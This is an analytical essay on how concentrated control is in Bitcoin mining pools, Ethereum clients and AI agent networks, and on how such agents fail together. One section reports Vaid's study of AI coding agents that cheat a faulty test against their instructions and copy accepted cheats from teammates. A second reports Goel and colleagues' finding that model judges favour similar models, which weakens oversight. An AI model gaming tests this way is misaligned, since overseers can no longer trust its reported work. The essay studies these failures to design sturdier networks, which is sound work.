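Each Bitcoin block begins with a transaction that pays the miner's reward. Mining pools usually put a short text tag, such as "/F2Pool/", in that transaction, and websites count these tags to estimate each pool's share of the computing power. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker run by a company that sells and repairs mining machines, gave these shares for the month to mid-June 2026: Foundry 27.15%, AntPool 18.98%, F2Pool 11.87%, SpiderPool 10.34% and ViaBTC 8.29%. The two largest pools together had 46.1% and the three largest had 58%, so the coefficient at one half was 3.

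The coefficient is lower for attacks that require less computing power. Selfish mining, for example, can be profitable with just over a quarter of the total. Foundry alone had more than that, so the coefficient at one quarter was 1.

These counts treat every tag as a separate controller. But each pool chooses its own tag, and two pools with different tags can take their blocks from the same source.

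### How 0xB10C compared the pools' blocks

A block template is the ordered list of transactions that a pool's miners are to put into the next block. Who writes the template matters more for censorship than whose name is on the block.

Pools don't publish their templates, but the jobs they send to miners reveal something about them. A job contains a short series of hashes, called Merkle branches, from which a miner can calculate a fingerprint of the whole block without seeing the transactions. The first branch covers one transaction, the second two, the third four, and so on, up to thousands. If two pools send identical branches, their templates contain the same transactions in the same order.

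Anyone can connect to a mining pool as a miner would and receive its jobs. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), the pseudonymous Bitcoin developer 0xB10C collected about 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool settings between June and September 2024, and compared the latest jobs every five minutes. The early branches in a job cover few transactions, so 0xB10C gave the last branch half of the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If the first seven of ten branches match, the weighted score is about 12.5%, whereas simply counting matches would give a misleading 70%.

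Two pools that probably used ordinary, unconnected Bitcoin software scored 1%, which suggests what to expect from independent pools. AntPool scored 99% with Poolin and 98% with BTC.com (later renamed CloverPool). Braiins scored 89% with Ultimus and 32% with AntPool, the latter well above the 1% baseline but far from identical. 0xB10C suggested that these templates might come from two connected computers that give priority to the same transactions.

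The pools' relationships also changed during the study. BTC.com used the same templates as Braiins and Ultimus for about a day in June, and Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's templates to AntPool's in August. A list of who controls whom can therefore go out of date within weeks.

The test works better for finding links than for ruling them out. Two pools could include the same transactions in a slightly different order and score near zero. A pool may also send different jobs from different servers, and 0xB10C connected only to the nearest ones.

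In March 2025, the developer of a site that monitors mining jobs noticed that AntPool, BTC.com, Ultimus, Rawpool and Poolin were sending out jobs for invalid blocks, which would have created more new coins than the rules allow. In *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks*, 0xB10C attributed this to a bug in AntPool's software and agreed that it was further evidence of a shared source. A shared mistake is stronger evidence than similar transaction choices, because independent pools seeking the highest fees will often pick similar transactions anyway.

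These pools became known as "AntPool & friends". mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* describes the smaller ones as proxies that pass AntPool's jobs on to their own miners instead of producing templates themselves. Most kept their own tags and payment addresses, so nobody could have discovered the arrangement from the blockchain alone. No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'* reports speculation about one possible motive, that AntPool's owner, the machine manufacturer Bitmain, insures the smaller pools against runs of bad luck.

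### Three pools or two

0xB10C's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) lists the suspected members as of April 2025: AntPool, Poolin, BTC.com, Braiins, Ultimus, Binance Pool, SecPool, SigmaPool, Rawpool, Luxor and Mining Squared. Eight of these pools appear in D-Central's table for June 2026. Together they had about 30.5% of the blocks, more than Foundry, and with Foundry they had 57.7%. Counting these pools as one party therefore lowers the coefficient at one half from 3 to 2.

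The same change raises the HHI from 1,491 to about 2,030. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. D-Central uses outdated bands, in which anything below 1,500 is unconcentrated and anything from 1,500 to 2,500 is moderately concentrated.

The answer of 2 depends on a list that 0xB10C had inferred from the pools' behaviour more than a year earlier. Some of the list could be wrong, so the next table adds Foundry's share to different versions of the group.

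| Pools counted with AntPool | Group's share | Group plus Foundry | Coefficient at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 46.1% | 3 |
| Only Poolin and BTC.com, which had the closest template matches | 19.5% | 46.7% | 3 |
| The whole list except SecPool and Luxor | 23.0% | 50.1% | 2 |
| The whole list | 30.5% | 57.7% | 2 |
| The whole list and SpiderPool | 40.9% | 68.0% | 2 |

If only the closest matches are counted, the coefficient stays at 3, so the lower figure depends on the weaker links, especially those of SecPool and Luxor. 0xB10C left SpiderPool off the list because there was not enough evidence. Adding it would not change the coefficient at the one-half threshold, but it would raise the group's share above one third. At that size, selfish mining is profitable even if no honest miner sides with the pool.

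*F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) reports that when two competing blocks appeared almost at once in July 2026, Poolin, Ultimus, Binance Pool and BTC.com all switched from one block to the other after about seven seconds, while AntPool did not switch. The timing suggests that the four pools still had a common source, but they can't all have been copying AntPool's jobs directly at that moment.

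The group split again in August. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026), 0xB10C suspected that Poolin and AntPool got their templates from different but connected computers. One company could run both computers, or two companies could have a contract. 0xB10C had cautioned in 2024 that nobody had proved that a single entity was behind the pools. In July 2026, *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) still described checking the list against another data source as a plan.

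It therefore makes sense to give the coefficient as a range. For June 2026, it was 3 if every name was independent and 2 if most of the suspected links were real.

### From May 2017 to late 2026

0xB10C also tracked concentration over time with a Mining Centralization Index, which adds up the shares of the largest two to six pools. Bitcoin mining was least concentrated in May 2017.

| Period | Largest two pools | Largest six pools |
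|---|---|---|
| May 2017, by name | under 30% | under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022, by name | about 35% | about 75% |
| December 2023, by name | over 55% | 90% |
| 2023 to early 2025, suspected proxies merged | 60% to 70% | 96% to 99% |

The merged figures for 2023 are probably somewhat too high, because 0xB10C assumed that every suspected member had joined the group by the start of that year. mainnet.observer's *Mining Centralization Index (with proxy pools)* dates the first arrivals to around the third quarter of 2022 and puts the group's share in May 2024 at about 40%. The rise after 2022 also appears in the shares by name, so it doesn't depend on the proxies.

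The coefficient had not changed by autumn 2026. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* covers the week to about 4 October and lists Foundry with 26.6% of the blocks, AntPool with 21.0%, F2Pool with 16.4% and ViaBTC with 9.8%. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, one of the suspected proxies. If each named pool is counted separately, it still took three to pass one half. The suspected group had about 31.8%, or 58.3% together with Foundry, so counting the group as one party again reduces the number to two.

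Meanwhile, two members of the group were declining. Poolin filed for bankruptcy protection in July, according to 吴说区块链's *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026), a Chinese monthly review of the mining industry. Binance Pool was due to close on 10 November. It had once held more than 2% of the computing power, but in the week before, it found only one of about 925 blocks, according to 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026). A closure like this reduces the number of pools but doesn't necessarily spread control more widely, because the miners need a new pool. 中财网 expected many to join Foundry, AntPool or F2Pool.

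### Tracing agents to their controllers

This problem is worse for an analyst of an agent network, because creating a new agent name takes almost no resources, whereas a mining pool needs real computing power to appear in the tables. Each kind of evidence from mining has a rough equivalent for agents, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence that agents share a controller | Similar evidence in mining | Innocent explanation |
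|---|---|---|
| The same owner or operator account in the registry | A SigmaPool server sent out jobs tagged as SecPool's | A platform registers agents on behalf of its customers |
| First funds from the same wallet | Several pools' rewards were spent in one transaction | An exchange pays many customers from one wallet |
| The same server or network address | Pools' jobs arrive at the same moment | Unrelated customers rent from one cloud company |
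| Nearly identical prompts or tool settings | Identical block templates | Both operators copied a public example |
| The same base model and version, judging by characteristic answers | The same version of Bitcoin's software | The model is popular |
| Changes of behaviour at the same moment, or the same unusual mistake | Four pools changed blocks together; five sent the same invalid jobs | The agents reacted to the same news, or their shared model has a flaw |

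The study of the ERC-8004 registries described earlier has begun some of this work, using shared funding to flag probable fake reviewers. But wallets show who paid for an agent, and that may not be the person who directs it. In mining, for example, F2Pool's rewards turned up in the same transaction as those of AntPool, Braiins, Binance Pool and SecPool, which suggests a financial link. But F2Pool builds its templates on its own computers, and they resembled none of the other pools' templates, so it counts as a separate controller for the question of who could censor payments.

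0xB10C's method of comparing templates could carry over to agents. An analyst could send many agents the same test questions at the same time and compare their answers, reasons and response times. The comparison needs a baseline, as it did in mining, but the baseline would be higher here because two unrelated agents on the same base model are likely to give similar answers. The analyst should first measure how similar agents are when they share a model but are known to have different owners. Only similarity well above that level would point to a common controller. Repeating the test would show when an agent changes its model or instructions, and whether others change with it.

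Small participants are hard to classify with any method. *Bitcoin Core versions run by mining pools* (2025) used the first block in which each pool included a new type of transaction to estimate when the pool had upgraded its software, but Braiins and SecPool mined too few blocks for an estimate. An agent that votes twice a month will leave equally little evidence, and an attacker who knows this can spread control over many agents that rarely act.

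Participants grouped under one name may also act independently. In a few pools, such as Ocean, miners can build their own block templates, so treating the pool as one controller overstates its power over which payments go through. Similarly, a platform that registers thousands of agents and then hands them over to customers may control none of them. An analyst should ask what a party could make the agents do today, before anyone has time to react, and count that party as their controller only for those actions.

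### Objections to the coefficient

Harding criticized Srinivasan and Lee's proposal soon after it appeared. In *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, he objected, among other things, that all six of their layers rely on data that people report about themselves or can easily fake. Miners choose the names they put in blocks, nodes can announce a false software version, exchanges have published inflated trading volumes, and one owner can spread coins over any number of addresses. Analysts have to use their judgement to correct for this, which makes comparisons between systems less reliable.

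The discovery of AntPool's suspected proxies later supported this objection. But these errors mostly make the coefficient too high, because people who want to hide their power split it among several names. A low coefficient is therefore good reason to worry, unless a name on the list stands for many independent parties. A high coefficient is reassuring only to the extent that there is evidence the names are independent.

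Harding went further and argued that much of this information should be impossible to collect. Small, anonymous miners are harder for a government or a criminal to pressure, and he thought better privacy was worth the loss of easy measurement. Agent networks face the same conflict, since forcing every operator to reveal its owner would improve the count but also produce a list of targets. An auditor could reduce the problem by checking ownership in confidence and publishing only the resulting shares, but members would then have to trust the auditor too.

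He also objected that the measure covers only majority control, although a smaller miner can also reverse payments if it is willing to risk some money. He estimated that payments with six blocks on top of them are quite safe only if no miner has more than 10% of the computing power. Similarly, 0xB10C says that a pool with 40%, roughly what AntPool's group had in May 2024, has about an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks. This is a reason to calculate the coefficient at several thresholds, including the one at which cheating becomes profitable.

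Raising the coefficient is not always an improvement, either. Srinivasan and Lee suggested that Bitcoin would be safer if more nodes ran alternative programs. Harding replied that two programs meant to follow the same rules may differ by accident, and that such a bug could split the network. It would be unwise to set a target for every layer without asking what could go wrong in trying to reach it.

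Some systems have no clear threshold, because a single persuasive agent or one extreme rating can swing the result. The designer can estimate a threshold by adding hostile agents one at a time until the results go wrong. This gives only an upper limit, since a cleverer attacker might need fewer. If one hostile agent is enough, the coefficient is 1, and the designer needs to fix the voting rule before counting operators.

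The count is also subject to chance. A pool's share of the blocks is only an estimate of its share of the computing power, because finding a block is a matter of luck. For a pool with a share *p* of *n* blocks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Over a month of 4,320 blocks, a share near one half has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Foundry and the full AntPool group together had 57.7% in June 2026, clearly more than half. Without SecPool and Luxor, their combined share was only six blocks above half, which could easily be luck.

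A single week's count is even less reliable. Foundry and AntPool together had 47.6% of the 1,008 blocks in the week to about 4 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so two pools may already have held a majority, counting by name alone. The pools' actual shares also change over time. An earlier version of Hashrate Index's table, for a week around mid-May, listed Foundry at 31.6% and AntPool at 15.3%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain both changes between May and October, so some miners had probably switched pools.

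Longer periods reduce the noise but hide recent moves, so it helps to calculate the coefficient over both a week and several months. D-Central does this for Bitcoin and, counting parties by name, found a coefficient of 3 for every period from a week to a year. In an agent network that records every vote, an analyst can count all the votes and avoid sampling error. Most of the uncertainty then comes from deciding which agents belong together. The analyst can show how much this matters by calculating the coefficient once with only the proven links and once with the suspected ones added. If the network can tolerate one result but not the other, the suspected links are the ones to investigate first.

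## Checking whether agents fail together

Counting owners shows how many parties could misuse their votes on purpose, but agents with different owners can also fail together by accident. An honest mistake counts towards the fault threshold just as an attack does. Suppose 60 of 100 agents run on the same base model, and a certain invoice layout makes that model misread the total. Whenever an invoice with that layout arrives, 60 agents are faulty, far above a one-third threshold, even if each has a different owner. A high Nakamoto coefficient for operators gives no protection against this kind of correlated failure.

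### Nine agents and one vote

Nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least five agents are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(9 − *k*), for *k* from 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of nine. The sum is about 0.09%, or one vote in 1,100.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all nine at once. This cause makes every agent wrong on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each agent errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 10%. The vote now fails about 5% of the time, or 56 times as often as before, almost always because of the shared cause. Testing the agents one by one would not reveal the difference, because each is still right 90% of the time.

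Adding agents doesn't help either. With 21 agents instead of nine, independent errors would make the majority wrong about once in 740,000 votes, but the shared cause would still do so once in 20. Even if only a tenth of each agent's errors have a common cause, the nine-agent vote fails 1.1% of the time.

### Ethereum's separately written programs

Ethereum's developers have tried to prevent this kind of failure for years. Every Ethereum node runs two programs, called clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client exchanges votes with other nodes. Separate teams have written several versions of each from a common specification, so a bug in one should leave the others working.

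According to *Client diversity*, part of Ethereum's documentation, a bug in a consensus client with more than a third of the network could stop blocks from becoming final. If the client had two thirds, the bug could make the network finalize an invalid chain, and validators stuck on that chain could lose up to their entire 32 ETH trying to leave it.

The second threshold is not strict. Edgington (2026) explains in *Part 2* of an online book about Ethereum that a faulty client with somewhat less than two thirds of the stake could still get its chain finalized, because the penalties for absence gradually reduce the stake of everyone who is not voting on that chain. If the faulty client has 60%, for example, its chain can be finalized once the other 40% shrinks to 30% of the original total.

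The arrangement worked on 4 December 2025. Out-of-date votes from other nodes made Prysm, a consensus client, repeat so many old calculations that nearly every node running it stopped responding in time. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that participation fell to 75% and that 248 of 1,344 slots went without a block over about four and a half hours. Blocks still became final because participation stayed above the required two thirds. Prysm had about 31% of the network that autumn, only just below the one-third share at which its failure could have stopped blocks from becoming final.

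An earlier failure went further because two clients shared a weakness. On 11 and 12 May 2023, old votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Prysm had only about 33% of the network, but participation dropped to 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second, and finality stopped both times. The network recovered by itself, partly because a third client, Lighthouse, discarded the old votes. Offchain Labs points out that this would have been the wrong choice if the chain had really split. The developers' different trade-offs helped the network more than simply having several clients did.

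The worst case so far was on Holesky, a public network for testing Ethereum upgrades. On 24 February 2025, three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block because all three had the same wrong address in their settings, according to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. Two smaller clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it.

ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes how close the invalid chain came to being final. Within an hour, 65% of the stake had voted for it. The share then reached 71%, enough for the first of the two rounds of voting that finality requires. ChainSafe and the Lighthouse team shut down their own validators to keep the second round from succeeding. An unrelated bug may have helped by keeping another 5% to 6% of the stake offline at the critical time.

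Validators that had voted for the invalid chain could not simply switch chains, because Ethereum penalizes contradictory votes. Holesky took two weeks to finalize blocks again, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum’s Holesky Hits Finality After 2 Weeks as Pectra Testing Continues* (2025). So many validators left that the wait to exit grew to a year, and developers opened a new test network. Nixo (2025) stresses in *Checkpoint*, an update on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that the wrong setting affected only test networks. But the incident shows that separately written programs can fail together if their developers copy the same setting.

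### Have the shares evened out?

Usage has become more balanced across execution clients. Geth once ran on 84% of validators, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. But among consensus clients, one dominant program has replaced another. Prysm had 68.1% of validators in January 2022, by Edgington's figures, and Lighthouse now has more than half of the nodes. The table compares the October 2025 shares in *Client diversity* with a June 2026 count from Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*.

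| Client | Type | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | Execution | 41% | 39.5% |
| Nethermind | Execution | 38% | 27.2% |
| Besu | Execution | 16% | 11.5% |
| Reth | Execution | 2% | 14.6% |
| Lighthouse | Consensus | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Prysm | Consensus | 30.9% | 21.3% |
| Teku | Consensus | 13.9% | 9.3% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Ethernodes counts nodes and a single node can run thousands of validators. But Lido, a service that stakes ETH for its customers, also put Lighthouse at 51% of the whole network at the end of 2025, up five percentage points from a year earlier.

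Offchain Labs links part of Lighthouse's rise to the Prysm failure. If that is right, operators responded to a bug in one client by moving to another, which made a bug in that client more dangerous. The evidence is mixed, though, because a reader's summary of the post *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, on the forum of the research company Flashbots, mentions little switching after the outage. *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Lighthouse's developers released a security patch in November 2026 that they called high-priority, without yet describing the flaws. A serious flaw in Lighthouse alone could now stop finality.

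Coordination can spread validators more evenly across clients. At the end of 2025, no consensus client ran more than 33% of Lido's own validators. By mid-2026, the two largest execution clients each ran about a third of the validators in Lido's main group of operators, according to Lido's *Staking Modules Updates* (2026). But the three execution clients that failed on Holesky still ran 78% of the nodes in the June count. Even if each ran less than a third, the share affected by another mistake common to all three would pass both danger lines.

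### Shared errors in language models

Language models are more likely than ledger programs to share flaws, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Test | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
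|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. But the more accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and designs, so buying from several providers doesn't guarantee that agents will fail independently. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

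Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers screening the same applicants. Each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since a poor candidate should do badly everywhere, but the result shows that consulting a second model may add little.

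These agreement rates can't go straight into the nine-agent calculation. They describe what happens once two models are both wrong, and leave out how often that happens. An older measure called error consistency fills this gap:

*k* = (*observed* − *expected*)/(1 − *expected*),

where *observed* is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *expected* is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). A score of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means that the models always fail on the same questions. Any two of the nine agents with half their errors in common would score 0.47.

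In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence in each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

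They also found, after controlling for accuracy, that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was clearly better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If validators in an agent network run on models similar to the workers' models, they will tend to approve the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

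Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and multiple-choice tests may not reflect how agents fail on long tasks. More capable models tended to share more errors, which suggests that today's models could share even more, but a designer should measure this for the models in use.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that start out behaving differently can also become alike by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

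When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The cheating could start without a bad agent. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

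Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied the approach. For accepted cheats, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a working method, so designers may want to keep it out of the shared record, though Vaid did not test this.

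Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the unplanted agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. The timing of warnings mattered in a separate experiment, where 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if it had not.

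These results have important limits. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for 16,129 of the agents, including all those in the networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. An earlier study that Vaid cites ranked the companies' models differently, so resistance may depend on the set-up. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

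The outcome resembles capture because the group's work no longer follows the members' rules and honest agents struggle to correct it, but nobody is in command. An analyst who traced all the cheating agents might find that each had a different owner, and would find no payments or messages arranging the result. An attacker could also start the process deliberately with a single agent, which would have almost no weight in a vote. Cheaters, including the planted agents, made up about 23% of a silent network after three rounds, still below a one-third threshold but far above the one agent in 256 that started it.

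### A test for joint failure

A designer can measure both kinds of failure before the network handles anything valuable:

1. Collect several hundred inputs with known correct answers. Include hard cases and corrupted ones, such as a contract with hidden instructions, a forged source or a faulty software test.
2. Give each input to all the agents without letting them communicate, and record every answer.
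3. Count the inputs on which more agents failed than the voting rule can survive. For each pair of agents, compare how often both failed with the product of their separate error rates.
4. Repeat the test with communication switched on and one planted agent that gives a wrong answer or cheats. Count how many others follow.

Comparing agents in pairs gives an early warning. On 300 inputs, two independent agents that are each wrong 10% of the time should fail together on about three. If half of their errors have a common cause, they will fail together on about 16. Agents may also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, which makes the cause harder to identify but damages the vote just as much.

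Even if the majority never fails on *n* test inputs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 1% for 300 inputs, and it would take more than 3,000 to show that the rate is no higher than the 0.09% expected from independent errors. Tests can also miss failures that have rare triggers. The code behind the December 2025 failure had run on Ethereum's test networks for a month without trouble because nothing there triggered the bug. Offchain Labs suggests adding misbehaving nodes to tests at realistic scale. The equivalent for agents is to keep adding new kinds of corrupted input, and to repeat the test whenever a provider updates a base model, since an update can change every agent that uses it on the same day.

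### What mixing models costs

If the test finds many joint failures, the obvious response is to use several base models, which usually means accepting some less accurate ones. The next table extends the nine-agent example to three agents on each of three models. As before, half of each agent's errors come from a cause shared by every agent on its model.

| Models behind the nine agents | How often the vote fails |
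|---|---|
| One model, wrong 10% of the time | 5.0% |
| Three models, each wrong 10%, with unrelated faults | 1.2% |
| The same three, but half of the shared faults hit all of them | 2.9% |
| One model wrong 10% and two wrong 20%, with unrelated faults | 3.9% |
| One model wrong 10% and two wrong 30%, with unrelated faults | 8.2% |

Mixing models can be worth it even if two of the three make twice as many mistakes as the third, but not if they make three times as many. Given what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, the third row is probably closer to reality than the second. If weaker models also share faults with the strong one, mixing helps less but still brings in their extra mistakes, so a designer should put measured error rates into this calculation before adding weaker models.

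Protocols with a one-third limit also need a minimum number of models. A network of nine agents can tolerate only two faults, so no model should run more than two agents, and the network would need at least five models. In a large network, four models that each run a quarter of the agents would be enough to survive the failure of any one model.

Each extra model also needs its own contract, tests and security checks, and some agents will be slower or more expensive. But mixing models may protect against contagion better than the table suggests, because Vaid found large differences between them. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate to 96% on one model and 58% on another, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat at all. A model that resists copying can warn the others, if they get the warning before the system accepts the bad work.

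A model too weak to vote may still be useful as an alarm. Some Ethereum operators connect a validator to several clients and let it vote only when enough of them agree. An agent's owner could similarly have a second, cheaper model check important decisions and send disagreements to a person. The weaker model's mistakes would then cause delays and extra reviews but could not change the result of the vote.

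## Predicting how control will concentrate

Counting controllers and testing for shared failures both assess an existing network. Rules are easiest to change before launch, so a designer also needs to estimate who will hold control once members start acting in their own interest. Designers can learn from the long record of decentralized ledgers. Anyone could join these ledgers, but control still became concentrated among a few participants without any attack, mainly because members found it cheaper or easier to join a large participant than to take part alone.

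### Steadier pay in a pool

A miner with one hundred-thousandth of Bitcoin's computing power can expect to win one block in 100,000. A new block appears about every ten minutes, so the average wait for a win is about 694 days. The miner pays for electricity every month but has a 59% chance of winning nothing in a year and a 7% chance of winning nothing in five.

Suppose the miner joins a pool with 20% of the network's power. The pool wins a block about every 50 minutes. Each block pays 3.125 bitcoins plus transaction fees, and the miner's share is about 0.135 bitcoins a month. In about 19 months out of 20, luck would change that amount by no more than 7%. The pool charges a fee, so the miner earns slightly less on average than by mining alone, but the income is steady enough to pay bills.

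Larger pools have steadier income, but the benefit shrinks as they grow. A pool with 1% of the network's power would usually see its monthly income vary by up to 30% either way. That falls to 13% for a pool with 5% and 7% for one with 20%, but doubling the pool to 40% only reduces it to 5%. Smoothing therefore explains why miners form pools and why tiny pools struggle to keep members, but not why Foundry mines more than a quarter of Bitcoin's blocks.

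### Costs that are the same at any size

Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, write a miner's expected profit per block as

profit = *B* × (share of computing power) − *c*₁ × (computing power) − *c*₂,

where *B* is the block reward, *c*₁ is the electricity cost per unit of power, and *c*₂ is the cost of running a node, such as storing the ledger. Since *c*₂ is the same for a small miner as for a large one, a hundred miners who merge into one node save 99 times *c*₂.

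The mining pools P2Pool and SmartPool gave miners steady pay without a central operator, but each member had to run a full node. Few miners joined. Kwon and colleagues blame the cost of running a node, though the extra effort may also have put miners off.

Fixed costs also limit how many participants a network can support. Suppose an agent network pays its validators $10,000 a month in proportion to their voting weight, and each validator costs $50 a month to run. A validator with less than 0.5% of the weight loses money, so at most 200 can break even, and the number reaches 200 only if they all have equal weight.

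Large miners have a further advantage if they get cheaper electricity or better machines. *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) cites models in which such differences alone lead to extreme concentration. It argues that staking avoids this problem because everyone buys coins at the same market price. But running a node still costs money.

### Leaving the choice to someone else

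Delegating stake takes less work than running a validator, but delegators still have to choose a validator and monitor it. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf et al., 2026) studied this on Solana, the largest blockchain where anyone can become a validator and voting power follows delegated stake. Each validator sets a commission, the share of the voting rewards it keeps. The study found 309 validators that switched their commission between 0% and 100%, two of them more than 170 times each, possibly to profit from delegators who weren't paying attention.

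Stake pools and exchanges save their customers this work by choosing validators for them, and those customers earned close to the median of 4.6% a year. Individuals who chose their own validators earned anywhere from 3% or less to over 5%. Using an intermediary is reasonable for most people, but it means that a few companies, rather than many owners, decide who gets voting power. On EOS, where token holders elect the block producers, turnout has been below 5%, and accounts that vote on behalf of others control roughly 70% of the voting weight.

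Attempts to prevent delegation have tended to change its form. Researchers designed mining puzzles that would let pool members steal the block reward, so that operators would not risk sharing out the work. Kwon and colleagues point out that people can still pay a company to mine for them on its own machines, and many do. When a validator on Polkadot, a proof-of-stake blockchain, already has many backers, the system pays nothing on delegated stake beyond a cut-off. According to Sokoto and colleagues, the minimum needed to delegate directly became high and unpredictable, and most small holders moved to pools.

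### Moving close to the others

Solana schedules a new block about every 400 milliseconds, so validators with fast connections to the rest of the network perform better and earn more. Over the 15 months of the study, Germany's share of the stake rose from about 10% to 30%, mostly because validators moved to data centres in Frankfurt, which has one of the world's largest internet exchange points. On some dates, validators in Germany held a third of the stake, enough to block consensus. The combined share of the top five countries rose from 70% to 80%. Validators in the same country may have different owners, but one court order or power failure could affect them all.

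The advantage for an individual validator is less clear. Validators in Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Tokyo were more likely to gain delegators, but location had little effect on whether their total stake grew. In data centres with more than ten validators, 65% of them left the network, compared with 56% in less crowded data centres. Location should also matter less among agents that take minutes over a task, because being a few milliseconds faster rarely decides who gets paid.

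### Why equal power is almost out of reach

Kwon and colleagues asked whether a better reward rule could counteract these forces, and began by defining decentralization. A participant's effective power is the total power of all the nodes they run, including power delegated by others. A system is (*m*, *ε*, *δ*)-decentralized if at least *m* participants run nodes and the most powerful participant has at most 1 + *ε* times the effective power of the one at the *δ*-th percentile.

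For example, if *m* = 1,000, *ε* = 9 and *δ* = 50, at least 1,000 participants must run nodes, and the most powerful may have at most ten times the power of the median participant. Full decentralization means *m* is very large and both *ε* and *δ* are zero, so every participant has the same power.

A system is certain to reach the target eventually if its rewards meet four conditions:

1. At least *m* nodes make a profit.
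2. Participants do not gain by combining their power in fewer nodes if this would leave fewer than *m* participants running them.
3. No participant at or above the *δ*-th percentile gains by running several nodes instead of one.
4. Over time, the ratio between the largest node and the one at the *δ*-th percentile settles at or below 1 + *ε*.

The fourth condition requires small nodes to grow proportionally faster than large ones. One way to do this is to pay each node in proportion to the square root of its power. Suppose one node has 100 units of power and a hundred others have one unit each. If pay is proportional to power, the large node gets half of the rewards. Under the square-root rule, it gets 10/110, or about 9%, and each small node's power grows by ten times the percentage that the large node's does.

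But the large holder can split its power into 100 nodes of one unit each and get half of the rewards again. To prevent this, the system needs a Sybil cost, which is Kwon and colleagues' term for how much more one participant pays to run several nodes than separate participants would pay to run one each. An entry fee or a registration puzzle doesn't qualify, because a second node costs its owner no more than a first node costs a newcomer.

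A designer could instead reduce the total reward as the number of nodes rises, so that participants no longer gain by splitting. They would then earn more by merging, which violates the second condition.

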